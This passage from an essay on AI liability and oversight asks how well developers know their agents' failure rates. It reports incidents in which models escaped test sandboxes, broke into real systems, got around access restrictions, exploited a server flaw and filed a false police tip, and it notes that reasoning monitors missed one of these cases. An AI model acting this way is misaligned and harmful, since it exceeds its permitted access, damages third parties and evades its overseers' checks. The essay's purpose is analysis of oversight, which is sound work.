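The professional should be liable while the AI is inaccurate enough for the professional's checks to matter, and the developer should be liable once it is more accurate. In this example, liability should shift at a baseline of about 65%. The law could also divide liability between them. Giving the professional a larger share improves checking, while giving the developer a larger share improves accuracy, so the best split depends on which matters more. For AI agents, this suggests moving liability from the customer to the developer as human approval is phased out, because an agent that works alone has no reviewer to make more careful.

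Another option is to make the professional liable unless he can prove that he checked. This keeps him careful, sometimes more than is worthwhile, but courts have to establish whether he checked. Better checking can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy, because it expects to pay less in damages when the professional catches more errors.

If customers could see a system's accuracy, making the professional liable would be enough to get both the right checks and the right investment, because customers would pay for improvements. A trustworthy audit could therefore partly replace developer liability.

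De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer knows its system's accuracy and the risk of harm. With the numbers above, a developer that thought harm was half as likely as it is would improve accuracy only half as much as one that knew the true risk. Liability gives a developer a reason to care about harm but doesn't correct its estimate of the risk.

European law is moving towards developer liability. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but member states must adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The revised directive requires disclosure of evidence and lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. The presumption can help claimants even when nobody, including the developer, knows what went wrong and disclosure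 is therefore less useful.

### What developers found out late

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. Safety results are missing from the agent index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

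But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too. That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up research, not how often agents fail.

The developer's forecast of the speed-up seems to have been closer than an outsider's. METR's estimate was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, while the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is only one comparison, and the estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but it favours the view that developers know more.

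Developers have a weaker record of noticing failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. Anthropic later said the search had missed some runs. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, after holding the evidence for about seven months without knowing what it contained.

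Anthropic's understanding of the incidents changed too. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because a misconfigured test had connected the models to the internet and the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real, and that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint that the company had also given Congress the more reassuring explanation and later backed away from it.

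Incidents like these are rare enough that a developer might miss them. The first three involved six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one of the six. But when Anthropic rebuilt the situation, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A developer that had measured the average failure rate precisely could still have been surprised if it had never tested the circumstances in which failure was likely.

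More cases emerged in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around access restrictions and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered this only on 28 September, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

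Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met the regulator, so that case fits the assumption that developers know more. In its own cases, Anthropic had better access to the evidence but hadn't yet looked at it. It still found out before the police did, and it could search hundreds of millions of transcripts that no outsider could see. Most of these examples come from Anthropic partly because it publishes so much about its failures, so they don't show that other developers know their systems better than Anthropic knows its own.

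A developer's silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. The US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Anthropic may have had a figure that it preferred not to share, or it may not have counted.

The case for penalties is weaker when failures are rare, because a penalty spares the overseer a long trial only if the developer already knows its agent's failure rate. To learn that rate, the developer has to run a trial of similar length itself. Simulation may let it do this with fewer resources, but the simulation has to include the situations that cause failures.

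Reporting rules can also discourage developers from finding out how reliable their systems are. If a developer must report every failure it knows about, it has a reason not to search its logs. An overseer should therefore require developers to search their logs at regular intervals, and any penalty for a failure should be the same no matter who finds it.

### When evaluators examine the same models

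The closest thing to a direct comparison is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's conclusions about its own models. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

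METR and Anthropic disagreed more about later models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic had the data but drew too reassuring a conclusion from it.

Agreement between a developer and a reviewer is weak evidence that the developer is right when both rely on the same material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can spot a bad argument but can't easily discover a failure the developer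 missed.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind made for its models. DeepMind assumed that human oversight of AI systems inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of employees. One of the review's objections is that DeepMind asserted this without demonstrating it, and that people may check the AI's work less as they come to trust it and as its output grows. DeepMind might be right about its oversight, but a developer that hasn't measured something doesn't know much more about it than an outsider does.

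None of these reviews compares a predicted failure rate with an actual one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates its main claims in words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Nobody can later check how accurate these ratings were without knowing what probability Anthropic meant by each.

### Scoring predictions against failures

We would get better data if developers predicted, before releasing an agent, how many harmful failures it will have per 1,000 tasks of each kind. An outside evaluator would make its own prediction from public information, and a third party would count the failures. The next table shows invented results for four agents.

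| Agent | Actual failure rate | Developer's prediction | Outsider's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 7.5% |
| B | 4% | 2% | 7.5% |
| C | 8% | 4% | 7.5% |
| D | 16% | 8% | 7.5% |

The developers know more than the outsider, even though they are too optimistic about every agent and the outsider is right on average. Their predictions rank the agents correctly, and an overseer that doubled their predicted failure rates would get every rate exactly right. Consistent overconfidence is therefore not a reason to ignore developers. An overseer can correct for their usual optimism and then test whether their predictions still improve on the outsider's.

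When failures are rare, checking developers' predictions requires pooling results across many developers. If 50 developers each predict one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and each agent does 2,000 tasks, they should expect ten failures in total. Thirty failures would be strong evidence that developers as a group are overconfident, even though most of the agents would have failed once or not at all.

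The overseer shouldn't use these predictions to grant autonomy while it is testing them, because that would give developers a reason to make the predictions more favourable. The overseer could keep the predictions sealed until the results are in, or ask for forecasts that the developer's staff wrote for internal use before the release.

Measuring reliability also requires finding the failures. Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds 20 serious failures. An outside evaluator searches the same logs separately and finds 15, ten of which are on the developer's list. The evaluator has found half of the developer's 20. If it also found half of all the failures, there are about 30 in total, and five are on neither list. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same failures, which could easily happen if the developer and evaluator use similar tools. Anthropic's tests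 of new monitors that read a model's written reasoning showed that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.
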